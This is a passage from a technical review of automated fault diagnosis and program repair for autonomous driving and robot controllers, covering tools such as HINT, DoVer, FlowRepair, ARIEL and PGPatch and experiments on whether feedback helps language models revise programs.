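If the method finds a cause, the repaired system is guaranteed to satisfy the specification. This guarantee depends on the simulator being an exact, deterministic model of the system, and it covers only the violation analysed. Lu and colleagues use a single fixed starting state and acknowledge that the repaired car may fail from others.

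The result seems to conflict with their proof that the remaining differences are minimal. A successful run has fewer than 110 steps and looks up one cell per step, so more than 40 of the 153 changed cells play no part in it. Restoring those cells to their original values would not change the run. A likely explanation is that the method's third step goes through the table only once, and after later changes the car may no longer reach a cell that mattered when the method checked it.

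If the second step finds nothing, the method reports that the fault probably lies outside this component. A run of 3,838 failures gives 95% confidence that at most one table in a thousand works. But there are 20²⁵², or about 10³²⁸, possible tables, so even a tiny share of them can be an enormous number of repairs. Lu and colleagues make the same point about large search spaces.

### Swapping out parts of a driving system

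A complete driving system is too large to tabulate, but its components can also be tested in a simulator. The simulator already contains the exact position of every vehicle, so it can act as a perfectly working version of a component. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) built such substitutes in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*. To replace the control module, their tool moves the car exactly along the planned path. The control module is a possible cause only if the violation then disappears. On a benchmark of real bugs and injected faults, the tool identified the right component every time and the right message between components in over 98% of cases.

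*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that re-runs an accident, varying both the physical situation and the software's settings, to find the setting responsible. Feng and colleagues studied 12 categories of accident. The method needs a system built from separate modules. If a driving system is one large neural network, the method can identify the road user that triggered the accident but not a module or setting. An engineer still has to work out why the setting led to the crash, and Feng and colleagues leave the fix to future work.

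Repeated simulation takes a lot of computation. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) evaluates methods that look for the closest variant of a failing example that avoids the failure, and allows them 100 to 400 simulation runs. These methods also need a scenario that a simulator can reproduce, which may not be possible for an incident on a real road. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on software for heavy vehicles, therefore uses only the incident recording.

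### Diagnosing from the record alone

HINT, a system Zheng and colleagues built for Apollo, also avoids re-running the scenario. It traces the failure down to the code in two phases.

The first phase looks for the faulty module. A signal temporal logic monitor finds the interval in which robustness is below zero, and a language model describes the traffic scene from a top-down picture and the measured signals. In a second call, the model proposes which module might be at fault. Scripts then query the trace to check whether that module's output follows from its inputs and fits what happened next. A module can behave oddly because it received bad data or was compensating for an error elsewhere, so the model also has to judge whether the odd behaviour caused the failure.

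The second phase searches that module's code, limited to the parts that could have run in this scenario. One model reads only the design documents and writes down what each task should do. Another reads only the code and writes down what it does. HINT scores each task by

S = p₀ + (V − p₀) · R₁ · R₂,

where V is the size of the mismatch, R₁ and R₂ measure how reliable the two descriptions are, and p₀ is 1 divided by the number of candidate tasks. With ten tasks, a mismatch of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42. Poor documentation therefore pulls a large mismatch back towards the score of a blind guess.

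Zheng and colleagues tested HINT on 63 injected faults and 9 historical Apollo bugs. Starting from the failure, HINT ranked the faulty class (a unit of code grouping related functions) among its top five suspects in 42 of the injected cases and 7 of the real ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, did so in 18 and 5 with the same kinds of evidence. The gap on real bugs is only two cases, and both systems used a 2025 model, so a current model might narrow it. Without the scene description, HINT identified the right module in 3 of the 9 real cases instead of 8.

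These scores are possible because Zheng and colleagues built each case by putting one known fault into a working version of Apollo. HINT also assumes that a single module is mainly responsible, but a real accident may involve faults in several modules.

The behaviour program can also be a team of language models that pass messages to each other. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) has the members of such a team work out which of them caused a failure. Each agent reviews its own part in the session, notes anything suspicious about the others and casts a private vote. The method does not repeat the failed task. The tests used 121 cases from *Who&When*, a collection of failed sessions in which people had marked the responsible agent and step. They also used new cases from a system for robot-assisted walking therapy for children and a system for financial trading.

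In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents that reviewed independently and then voted were more accurate than a single language model that read the whole log, by up to 50 percentage points. The agents were less accurate when they read each other's reviews before voting, because they tended to agree on the same wrong culprit. Having them question each other afterwards broke up the false agreement but did not restore the accuracy.

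### Testing a diagnosis on the failed run

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question whether human labels are a good standard for such diagnoses. They reviewed 29 cases from *Who&When* and found the label uncertain in 14. In 9 of these, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In 7, the step the annotators had blamed contained no clear error. Some diagnoses may therefore be counted as wrong because the label is wrong.

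DoVer tests the diagnosis instead. It splits the failed session into separate attempts, and for each one a language model names a suspect step and writes a correction, such as a clearer instruction or a different plan. DoVer then restores the session to just before that step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue. It does this three times. If at least two runs succeed, the diagnosis counts as confirmed. If fewer succeed but the agents carried out the correction in at least two runs, the diagnosis is partly confirmed when they also got at least a fifth of the way further through the task, and refuted when they made less progress than that. In all other cases, the result is inconclusive.

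| Tasks | Corrections tested | Runs that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (AssistantBench) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Mixed research (GAIA, all levels) | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Easier research (GAIA, level 1) | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| School mathematics (GSMPlus) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

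One refuted diagnosis blamed an agent for not finding a file that it had already opened. In an inconclusive case, the correction told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. Ma and colleagues changed the program by adding the tool and improving PDF handling, after which DoVer could solve three of the inconclusive cases. DoVer's own corrections change one message in one session, so an engineer still has to turn a confirmed diagnosis into a lasting repair.

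Language models vary from run to run, so a repeated session can also succeed by luck. The same agent system had already failed all the tasks in the first two rows, and when Ma and colleagues ran it on them again without corrections, it solved 5 of 57. At that rate, two successes in three attempts would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so luck explains little of the 15% to 16% confirmed. The mathematics result is much weaker evidence, because the agents solved 91% of those problems at the first attempt and might well have solved many of the rest on a second try without correction.

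The remedy is to repeat the session both with and without the correction. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that does this for a single decision. The method keeps everything before the decision fixed, changes the information given to the model, and compares samples with and without the change. Re-running the whole task would be harder to interpret, since later steps can diverge for unrelated reasons.

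### When several changes would have prevented the failure

Even a well-controlled re-run may not single out one cause. Lu and colleagues started from three different working tables and got three different repairs, each of which got the mountain car to the top. Under their method, each repair has its own set of cells to blame. Ma and colleagues also found failed tasks that any one of several distinct corrections could rescue. Any of these fixes is enough to get the task done, but an engineer who wants to know what to rewrite needs some further reason to prefer one.

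A common answer is to choose the smallest change that prevents the violation, but that change may not be in the faulty component. In the overtaking case, a less cautious planner would have passed the stationary vehicle despite the wrong forecast. A re-run with that planner would be evidence for blaming the planner, although the error was in the prediction module. Ideal substitutes reduce this problem because they behave as the component should, rather than in whatever way prevents the violation. HINT also addresses it, by comparing the code with the design documents to check whether it departs from what its designers intended.

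FixDrive's repair for the car that turned across traffic has the same weakness. It prevents the crash with larger gaps but does not correct Apollo's wrong prediction about the other vehicle. If the same error occurs where a larger gap does not help, the car can still crash.

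## How do search and constraint solving produce a revised program?

Once a repair tool has a suspect component, it has to work out what to change. FixDrive uses a language model to make that choice. Some older tools try many small edits in a simulator and keep the ones that help, while others calculate the edit from the failure record or from a formula for correct behaviour.

### Why pass or fail is a poor guide

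Scoring program variants by the number of tests they pass gives a search little guidance when simulations are slow and failing tests are few. Arrieta, Valle and Ali (2024), in *Search-based Automated Program Repair of CPS Controllers Modeled in Simulink-Stateflow*, cite test times of 5 to 30 minutes in earlier industrial studies. Many falsifiers also stop at the first violation, so the engineer may have only one failing test. Every variant that fails that test gets the same score, so the search can only guess at random until a variant passes.

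If a controller has two faults and an edit fixes only one, the test still fails, so a pass-or-fail score rates the half-repaired program no higher than the original.

FlowRepair, the tool that Arrieta and colleagues built for Stateflow state machines, instead measures how long the failure lasts, how severe it is and how late it begins. Severity serves the same purpose as robustness, and duration adds information that is lost in a robustness score.

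FlowRepair counts an edit as progress only if it improves at least one measure of the violation and makes none worse. Suppose a fridge must stay below 8 degrees, and in the failing test it is too warm from second 40 to second 60, with a peak of 11 degrees. An edit that ends the violation at second 50 counts as progress if the start and peak stay the same, but one that lowers the peak to 9 degrees does not count if it also makes the violation start at second 35.

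Arrieta and colleagues included the time at which a failure starts to handle systems that never recover from one, such as a car that has left the road. However, this can steer the search towards an edit that delays the failure until just after the simulation ends, which passes the test without repairing anything.

### How FlowRepair searches

A Stateflow model consists of states, which contain actions, and transitions between them, which have conditions. FlowRepair has 15 kinds of edit.

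| Type | What FlowRepair edits |
|---|---|
| Replace (8) | a comparison, such as > for ≥; a logical operator, such as "and" for "or"; an arithmetic operator; a number; the time unit of a delay; the state a transition leads to; the state it starts from; the initial transition |
| Delete (4) | a state and its transitions; a transition; a variable in a state; one of several conditions on a transition |
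| Insert (3) | a condition on a transition; a variable in a state; an arithmetic operation |

With fewer kinds of edit, the tool could not express some repairs. With more, it would have more candidates to simulate. (Irshad and colleagues later replaced ten of the 15 with a language model, an experiment that the next section covers.)

The search keeps two archives, one for plausible repairs and one for partial repairs, which still fail the test but improve on the model they came from. At the start, the partial archive contains only the faulty model. The search then runs as follows:

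1. FlowRepair gives every state and transition a Tarantula score.
2. In the global search, it picks a model from the partial archive and a component of that model, favouring components with high scores. It applies a random edit and simulates the failing test.
3. If the model passes, it goes into the plausible archive. If it only improves, it goes into the partial archive and a local search begins.
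4. The local search keeps editing the same component. Half the time it repeats the kind of edit that helped, for example by trying another comparison. It gives up after 30 tries, but each new improvement restarts the count.

FlowRepair never deletes a partial repair, because it has no way to identify the ones that won't lead to a complete repair. When time runs out, an engineer inspects the archive of plausible repairs.

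The final evaluation, in *FlowRepair* (Arrieta, Valle and Ali, 2026), covers 19 faulty models of a pacemaker, a fridge, an automatic door and an elevator. The tool found plausible repairs for 18 of them and valid repairs for 16. These totals pool five one-hour runs per model. Irshad and colleagues' per-model results show that all five runs found a valid repair for only eight models, so a single run may not find one.

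The 2024 experiments, on nine of these models, also tested how much the search strategy contributes. FlowRepair found valid repairs for six models. A simpler version, which had no local search and kept only its latest partial repair, found them for three. On the three models that the simpler version repaired, the two performed about equally well. Many of the faults needed only one edit, and Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that random search could have repaired them.

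The tests were also unusually informative, because they specified the correct output at every moment of the run. The search has much less information to guide it when an engineer can supply only a rule, such as a speed limit.

The three models without a valid repair failed for different reasons:

- In one pacemaker model, a constant was 125 instead of 70. A single number replacement would have fixed it, but the same state sets 14 other variables, and the search never hit on the right number in the right place.
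- In one fridge model, a transition waited one second when it should have compared the temperature with a reference value. FlowRepair found a plausible repair but no valid one.
- In one door model, a transition started from the wrong state. FlowRepair has an edit for exactly this fault, yet each run produced about 13 plausible repairs on average and none were valid.

### ARIEL and the rules between driving features

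*Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) presents ARIEL, a tool that uses an archive of partial repairs. The paper applies it to two industrial driving systems, each with four features: cruise control, traffic sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. These features can send conflicting commands at once, so an ordered set of 204 rules determines which feature controls the car.

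In one failure, the car was following a fast vehicle past a sign that limited the speed to 50. The rule for cruise control came before the rule for traffic signs, so the car kept up with the vehicle ahead and ignored the sign.

ARIEL can reorder the rules or edit a rule's condition by changing a threshold, a comparison or an arithmetic operator. Here it moved the traffic sign rule ahead of the cruise control rule and increased the distance at which the sign rule takes effect, so that the car slows down before it reaches the sign.

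ARIEL chooses what to edit from only the conditions that the system evaluated at the moment of failure, and gives more weight to severe failures. The last moment of a record can be the wrong place to look, as the lorry example in the previous section shows, but it is more reasonable to look there for these rules because the system checks them again at every time step. If a distance threshold made the car brake too late for a pedestrian, the system is still checking that threshold when the car gets too close.

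Each candidate rule set has a separate score for each safety requirement, which is its worst violation of that requirement in any test. The archive keeps a candidate unless another is at least as good on every requirement and better on at least one. A rule set that repairs one failure can therefore stay in the archive until a later edit repairs another failure.

ARIEL creates and tests one variant at a time because simulation is slow. The first system had nine tests that took 20 minutes in total, and the second had seven that took 30. A standard evolutionary search with 40 variants would have needed about 20 hours per generation. ARIEL repaired every failure in all 20 runs on each system, after an average of 5 hours on the first and 11 on the second. That is only enough time to test about 15 and 22 variants, or somewhat more because a failing test ends early.

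Genetic programming with ten variants per generation never repaired all the failures within 16 hours. A random search that combined several edits repaired them all in 12 of 20 runs on one system and 5 of 20 on the other. The random search may have succeeded with so few candidates because ARIEL's ranking, which it also used, identifies the right rules, or because many different rule sets pass the tests. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

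Ben Abdessalem and colleagues also asked the company's lead engineers how they would repair the failures. In almost all cases, the engineers proposed adding a rule. ARIEL's repairs add no rules, and the engineers preferred them once they saw them, because a long list of rules is hard to maintain. However, ARIEL cannot add a rule even when the fault is a missing one.

### Calculating new thresholds from marked moments

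When the fault is a wrong number, a solver can find a better one without trial and error. *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2018) describes a tool for repairing robots whose state machines have the right states and transitions but the wrong thresholds, perhaps because the robot is now playing on a different carpet. After a run, the roboticist marks a few moments in the record at which the robot should have chosen a different state. The tool inserts the sensor readings from each moment into the code that chooses the next state, leaving a condition in which only the thresholds are unknown.

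Here is an invented example. A soccer robot switches from approaching the ball to kicking it when the ball is less than 80 millimetres away and its aim is off by less than 5 degrees. The roboticist marks two moments:

- At 84 millimetres and 3 degrees, the robot kept approaching but should have kicked.
- At 60 millimetres and 4.5 degrees, the robot kicked but should have kept approaching.

Let a be the change to the distance threshold and b the change to the angle threshold. The missed kick requires

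84 < 80 + a and 3 < 5 + b,

and the premature kick requires

60 ≥ 80 + a or 4.5 ≥ 5 + b.

Correcting the missed kick requires a to be greater than 4. This puts the distance threshold, 80 + a, above 84, so only a lower angle threshold can prevent the premature kick, with b at most −0.5. The smallest change that makes both corrections raises the distance threshold to just over 84 millimetres and lowers the angle threshold to 4.5 degrees.

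People sometimes give corrections that contradict each other, so the solver may ignore some at a price. It minimises

|a| + |b| + H × (number of ignored corrections),

where the user chooses H. With H = 10, satisfying both corrections is cheapest, at about 4.5. With H = 1, it is cheaper to ignore the missed kick and change only the angle, which costs 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The sum adds millimetres to degrees, so the result also depends on the units. If the program measured distance in metres, the change of 4 would become 0.004, and the solver would satisfy both corrections even with H = 1.

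This resembles filling the holes in the unfinished programs of Solar-Lezama and colleagues. Here the holes are thresholds, and the solution has to be right only at the marked moments rather than for all inputs.

Holtz and colleagues compared the solver with an exhaustive search over six thresholds of a soccer robot. In 20,000 random simulated scenarios, the robot succeeded 44% of the time with its original thresholds, and both methods raised this to 89%. The exhaustive search took 1,300 hours of processor time and the solver took 10 milliseconds, not counting the time a person spent marking the correct states.

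In another test, an expert had 30 minutes to tune three robot behaviours by hand. A robot that docks with a charging station never succeeded with the original thresholds or the expert's, but succeeded every time with the solver's after three corrections. A real soccer robot scored in about a quarter of 90 trials with thresholds tuned in simulation. Three corrections raised its success rate to 73%, and two more raised it to about 85%.

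The method cannot add states or transitions. It also does not adjust a threshold if the code takes its sine or cosine, because the solver cannot handle such functions of an unknown. More importantly, the calculation covers only single decisions. It ensures that the robot would kick given the recorded readings, but it does not predict where the ball would go. The new thresholds might also make the robot switch states earlier, so that it never reaches the marked moment. A solver's repair therefore needs to be tested by replay, like any other repair.

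### Building the repair from a formula

*PGPATCH* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2022) repairs autopilot software for drones and rovers using formulas that describe correct behaviour. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, had a fault in how it handled low batteries. The drone should fly home if it is more than 2 metres away and otherwise land on the spot. The formula for flying home is roughly "if the failsafe is on, the battery setting is 2 and the home distance is more than 2, then the mode is return". The code used an adjustable radius instead of 2 metres, so with some settings a drone that was almost home could climb 300 metres on a nearly empty battery.

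PGPatch matches the terms of the formula to variables in the code by name, and simulates the failure to rule out variables that play no part in it. The way the program breaks the formula then determines the type of repair:

- If the program acts when only some of the conditions hold, PGPatch rewrites the existing condition.
- If the program fails to act at any stage of the flight, PGPatch adds the missing check.
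- If the program stops checking after a certain stage, such as take-off, PGPatch copies the check into a loop that runs throughout the flight.
- If the program changes something that the formula says must not change, PGPatch disables the responsible statement.
- If a setting outside its documented range causes the failure, PGPatch adds a check that restores the default.

For the battery fault, PGPatch rewrote the condition to compare the distance with 2. The simulated drone still failed, because the code measures that distance in centimetres. PGPatch then tried other units, and dividing the distance by 100 worked. In the evaluation, 20 repairs succeeded only after unit corrections like this one.

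Besides one replay, PGPatch tests each repair with a suite of test flights and then with a falsifier that searches for new ways to trigger the same fault. Creating a repair took 12.5 minutes on average, and testing it took 2.8 hours.

PGPatch correctly repaired 258 of 297 faults (87%) in three autopilots. However, Kim and colleagues had selected faults that fitted one of the five types, and 135 of the 258 repairs were simple range checks on settings. In their survey of 1,257 past bugs, only 34% fitted any of the types. Most of the others needed something new, such as a feature, a loop or a mathematical formula.

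The person who writes the formula does much of the repair work. The researchers wrote 94 formulas for the 94 faults they took from the autopilots' development histories. Once somebody has written "more than 2", the tool mainly has to find where that condition belongs in the code. The tool still helps, because formulas are easier to write than repairs. In a study with 18 experienced developers and users, participants wrote 4.6 of 5 formulas correctly on average, but only 2 of 5 repairs by hand. A formula took them under 3 minutes and a manual repair about 32.

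### What each method needs and what came next

| | What it can change | What people supply | Simulation needed to find a repair | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowRepair | States, transitions, conditions and actions | A failing and a passing test with the correct outputs | 150 to 1,060 candidates per one-hour run in the 2024 experiments | Edits that help only in combination; exact numbers among many variables |
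| ARIEL | Conditions and order of rules | A test suite with a severity measure | About 15 to 22 candidates on average, each on the whole suite | Missing rules |
| Holtz and colleagues' solver | Thresholds | Marked moments with the correct state | None | Missing states and transitions; whatever follows the corrected decision |
| PGPatch | Conditions, range checks and single statements | A formula and an input that triggers the fault | Minutes to create a repair, then hours to test it | New features, loops and calculations |

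The methods that need little simulation to find a repair rely on a person to say what the right decision would have been. This also explains why solvers appear to get conflicting assessments. Valle (2025), in *Automated Repair of Cyber-Physical Systems*, rules out constraint-based repair for such systems because it does not scale, but Holtz and colleagues' solver is fast because it takes the motion of the robot and the ball from the record, instead of modelling it, and the correct state from the roboticist.

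Later work extended both approaches. *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair* (2020) applies the solver to autonomous driving as well as soccer, and uses forward simulation to generate corrections for transitions that should not happen. In 2024, Lyu, Zhang and Arcaini applied search to neural controllers, which have no readable thresholds or rules. Their method looks for new values for suspect weights and skips some tests to save time.

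*Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) suggests using deliberately altered versions of a driving system to guide the search for permanent repairs. It also warns that simulators such as CARLA do not produce identical runs. This would be a problem for a search like FlowRepair's, which archives an edit as a partial repair if all three of its measures improve. Suppose an edit has no effect, and each measure is equally likely to come out slightly better or worse by chance. All three would improve one time in eight if they vary independently, and half the time if they rise and fall together. Repeating each simulation would filter out many of these false improvements, but it would multiply the simulation time that these searches try to keep down.

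## Do language models revise better when they see how the last revision failed?

FlowRepair and ARIEL simulate each candidate repair and use the results to choose which to build on. A language model can propose those candidates in several ways. With independent sampling, as in FixDrive, the model gets the same prompt each time, with no information about earlier attempts. With blind mutation, it edits whatever program the search has selected, without information about how earlier edits performed. With feedback, it gets its last attempt along with a trace, a score or the violated part of the specification.

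The effect of feedback is easy to overestimate because a loop with feedback usually also gives the model more attempts, and more attempts alone raise the chance of success. A fair test gives the model the same number of attempts with and without feedback, but few experiments on autonomous systems do this.

### Language-model edits inside FlowRepair

Irshad and colleagues tested blind mutation by using a language model for ten of FlowRepair's 15 kinds of edit. These ten change the label of a state or transition, the text that contains its actions or conditions. The other five, which change the structure of the diagram, stayed the same, as did the rest of the search. For each label edit, the model received the current label, the available variables, instructions and a few worked examples, and returned one new label.

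FlowRepair still scored each simulation with its three measures of the failure, but the model never received the scores. The test used the same 19 faulty controllers, with five one-hour runs on each.

| Source of label edits | Controllers with a plausible repair | Controllers with a valid repair | Candidates per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowRepair's own edits | 18 | 16 | 150 to 1,060 (2024 experiments, nine controllers) |
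| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 62 to 675 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6 | 4 | 56 to 615 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5 | 4 | 75 to 713 |

Even the count of four valid repairs overstates how well the language models did. All three models repaired the fridge controller with the redundant temperature comparison, but the prompt contained that repair as a worked example.

FlowRepair never repaired the pacemaker controller with the wrong constant of 125, but GPT-5.5 did, with an average of 14 valid repairs per run. The correct value is a sensitivity setting divided by 5 and multiplied by 100. Between them, FlowRepair and GPT-5.5 repaired 17 of the 19 controllers, which is a reason to add a language model to the existing edits instead of replacing them.

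Surprisingly, none of the language models repaired a controller that needed "==" changed to ">=" or another that needed "*" changed to "+". They also failed on a fridge controller that had both the redundant comparison and a second faulty label.

Irshad and colleagues offer several explanations. The model received one label at a time, so it could not tell how the states were connected. Many faults required an exact value or expression. FlowRepair's edits are small and always well formed, while the model edited more freely and produced more useless candidates, which took up simulation time. Without feedback, the model may also have kept proposing the same nearly correct repairs.

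The experiment does not test whether missing feedback explains the gap. FlowRepair's random edits also make almost no use of feedback, yet they repaired four times as many controllers. Missing feedback therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although adding it might have narrowed the gap.

Irshad and colleagues warn against reading the result as a general limit of language models in program repair, because they tested only one way of connecting a model to a search. The one-hour limit also included time spent waiting for the model, so the experiment does not distinguish slow edits from bad ones. In addition, FlowRepair's settings had been tuned on the same controllers. One of their proposals is to tell the model how its last patch performed, for example that it shortened the failure by 40%, and ask it to refine the patch.

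### Loops that return the result to the model

*DrPlanner* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early system of this kind, and it improved planners that drove badly. It scored each planned path with a cost that penalises hard acceleration, sharp steering and straying from the lane centre or the desired speed. GPT-4 Turbo received the key parts of the planner's code, the cost split into its components, a target cost and some examples, and it rewrote the code. DrPlanner ran the new planner, then added to the next prompt the model's last diagnosis, the new cost or error message, and whether the planner was getting better or worse. The loop ended when the cost came within 10 of the target or the prompt reached the limit of 8,000 tokens.

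In one junction scenario, DrPlanner's first rewrite of the planner cut the cost from 4,607 to 753. The second caused an error. The third, written with the error message in the prompt, cut the cost to 4.65. Four rewrites of another planner gave costs of 169, 305, 148 and 198. Because a later rewrite can be worse, DrPlanner returns the best version instead of the last.

Lin and colleagues also removed the feedback in a test on 50 planners, with ten runs each. A run counted as a success if it lowered the cost at all. Single runs succeeded 68% of the time with feedback and 45% without. At least one of the ten runs succeeded for 98% of planners with feedback and 92% without, so extra attempts made up for most of the missing feedback. Extra attempts may also explain part of the gap between single runs, because a run with feedback can call the model several times. Lin and colleagues do not report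 how many calls a run without feedback made. If it made only one, a second independent call could have raised the success rate from 45% to as much as 70%.

Li and Zhao (2025), in *T³ Planner*, use signal temporal logic to check each stage of turning an instruction into robot motion:

1. A language model lists the places the robot should visit. The check computes the robustness of this route, ignoring deadlines.
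2. The model assigns a time to each place, and the check now includes the deadlines.
3. The model writes a controller in Python. The check looks for syntax errors, then simulates the controller on a library of test cases.

A negative robustness triggers another attempt. In the first two stages, the model gets its failed plan back and reflects on what went wrong. Li and Zhao's formula for the third stage doesn't include the failed result as an input, so the controller-writing loop may simply be trying again. It succeeded in all ten trials with an average of 2.20 calls, about as many as independent attempts with a 45% chance of success would need.

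With GPT-4o, T³ Planner succeeded on 84% to 92% of tasks in three simulated settings, compared with 50% to 61% for an earlier system, AutoTAMP. But T³ Planner works from a formula that people have checked. AutoTAMP has to translate the instruction into a formula itself, and most of its failures were translation errors.

Li and Zhao's ablation removes the formula from the first stage's prompt but keeps the feedback. Success fell from 96% to 22% in a game where the robot must collect keys before entering rooms, and only slightly in the other two settings. A precise requirement can therefore matter a great deal even before the model has failed. FixDrive's prompt includes the text of the law instead of a formula.

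Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write Python programs that play Atari games. After each of 20 episodes, the model received its latest program, the episode's states, actions and rewards, and the score, and then revised the program. In Pong, one program steered the paddle to the ball's current position and kept arriving late. After seeing the record, the model changed the program to aim for where the ball would be five time steps later, and the score rose from −8 to 18.

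Most revisions scored below the best earlier program in the same run (72% of 360 episodes), and the best program appeared at a median of episode 5. It would come near the end if the programs improved steadily, and around the tenth or eleventh episode on average if the 20 programs were independent. Ties could make the best score first appear earlier, but the result still suggests that most later rounds added little. One possible reason is that the loop always revises the latest program, even if an earlier one was better.

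Ahmed and colleagues did not run the Atari loop without feedback. They used independent drafts for simulated walking and balancing tasks, where Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six sets of features, such as body posture and forward speed, and a numerical search fitted the weights that turn these features into motor commands. Because the tasks and the model differed from those in the Atari experiments, comparing the two sets of results does not show which approach is better.

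### Feedback from a solver and from the room

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, check code for a robot arm before the arm carries out its task. Their loop, NeSyRo, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes a task specification and a Python program.
2. A constraint solver compares the two and reports which parts of the program violate the specification. The model revises until the check passes, with no stated limit on rounds.
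3. For each action, such as opening a drawer, a planner checks whether the action is possible given what the robot knows, and another language model estimates how likely it is to work. If the combined score is too low, the robot first runs a short program to gather information, for example by testing whether the drawer is locked. The model then rewrites that action.

One baseline isolates the effect of the solver's feedback by adding only step 2 to a simple system that writes the program once. Averaged over four types of task and four levels of missing information, success in simulation rose from 36% to 39%, a small difference given that each combination had about ten trials per repetition. The full loop reached 69%. Most of the improvement therefore came from step 3, where the robot could discover facts about the room that rewriting the program could not supply.

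The solver's check also has limited value because the model writes both the specification and the program, and may rewrite both after a failure. If the model misinterprets the instruction, the program can still pass.

In the same paper, success also depended heavily on the model. On long tasks with missing information, GPT-4o-mini succeeded 10% of the time without the loop and 45% with the full loop. OpenAI's o3 succeeded 45% of the time without the loop and 75% with it, so the loop still helped the stronger model.

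The clearest test of feedback in control design is *AI Control Scientist* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its language model sets the search ranges and scoring function for a numerical optimiser, which chooses the controller's numbers by trying out values in simulation. Before each new round, the model receives its earlier settings and the performance they led to. Without this history, but with the same number of rounds, the success rate levelled off at about 84% instead of over 90%. Model size made a larger difference on the hardest systems, where the success rate was 54% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 74% with a 235-billion-parameter one. On the simplest systems, the two were almost equal.

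### What happens when the number of attempts is equal

Researchers have run better-controlled experiments on ordinary programming tasks. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave three small code models up to eight retries on 378 short Python tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, by model size in billions of parameters.

| What the model received on each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
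|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| The original prompt only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| The same program with the actual test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Program, test output and an instruction to diagnose first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, test output seems to add 12 points compared with no retry, but it lowers the score by 6 points compared with plain retries. Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. When the prompt contained the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of plain retries. The penalty was smaller for models with better first attempts, and at 7B the differences were too small to be conclusive.

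Larger models seem to make better use of feedback. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compares up to five rounds of repair with five independent samples on a standard set of Python problems. Repair did at least as well as independent sampling for every model except the 8-billion-parameter one, and it used fewer tokens with all four.

The type of fault also matters. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) took tasks that models had failed to solve in a loop with error messages and allowed up to six more programs per task. These were either fresh samples or attempts in a repair loop that showed each variable's value next to the line that set it. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, the loop with traces repaired 299 of 1,014 failures, and fresh samples repaired 227. The advantage was greatest for the largest model, with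 58 repairs against 34. On LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, fresh samples did slightly better, repairing 29 of 449 failures against 22 with traces, though this could be chance.

Adnan and Kuhn's explanation is that a trace helps to find a slip, such as a wrong condition, but not to replace an unsuitable algorithm. They also show that learning only that an edit failed provides little information. If 1,000 edits are equally likely to be right, identifying the right one takes about 10 bits, and learning that one particular edit failed provides only log₂(1000/999) ≈ 0.0014 bits. However, the models made fewer repairs on BigCodeBench when given a trace for every failing test (261) than when given a trace for just the first (299).

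For a driving system, this suggests that a short trace around the violation could help the model correct a wrong threshold or condition, but would help less when the planner lacks the manoeuvre the situation requires.

### Separating feedback, attempts and model strength

The evidence is strongest for extra attempts, which can account for much of the apparent gain from feedback loops. A stronger model also helps considerably on hard tasks. The evidence for feedback is more mixed. Feedback added at least 6 points in *AI Control Scientist*, and NeSyRo's solver added about 3, but the smallest code models did worse with feedback. None of these experiments compares feedback with an equal number of independent attempts on a recorded driving violation, let alone using the strongest models of late 2026.

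Independent attempts are also faster to test, because an engineer with ten simulators can replay ten of them at once, while each round of feedback has to wait for the previous replay.

FixDrive's eight scenarios would suit a direct test. After a failed replay, the model would receive one of four prompts. The first would be the original prompt, and each of the others would add to the one before: the failed program, then the robustness and the violated formula, then a short trace. The test would use both a weaker and a stronger model, with the same number of replays for every prompt. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) describes a similar design for ordinary code, which also includes a general instruction to try again. In the stuck-car scenario, where 15% of suggestions worked, reliably detecting a rise to 30% would take about 120 suggestions per prompt. At FixDrive's price of $0.08 per suggestion,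 each prompt would cost about $10, so the replays would be the main expense.

A more useful test of FlowRepair would fix the number of simulated candidates instead of the time. GPT-5.5 could then make edits given only the label, the whole diagram, or the label and FlowRepair's three measures of the last failure. For *Code to Control*, a fair baseline would be 20 independently written programs per game. Another version that always revises the best program so far would show whether later rounds do poorly because of the feedback or because they build on a worse program.

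## What does a passing replay show?

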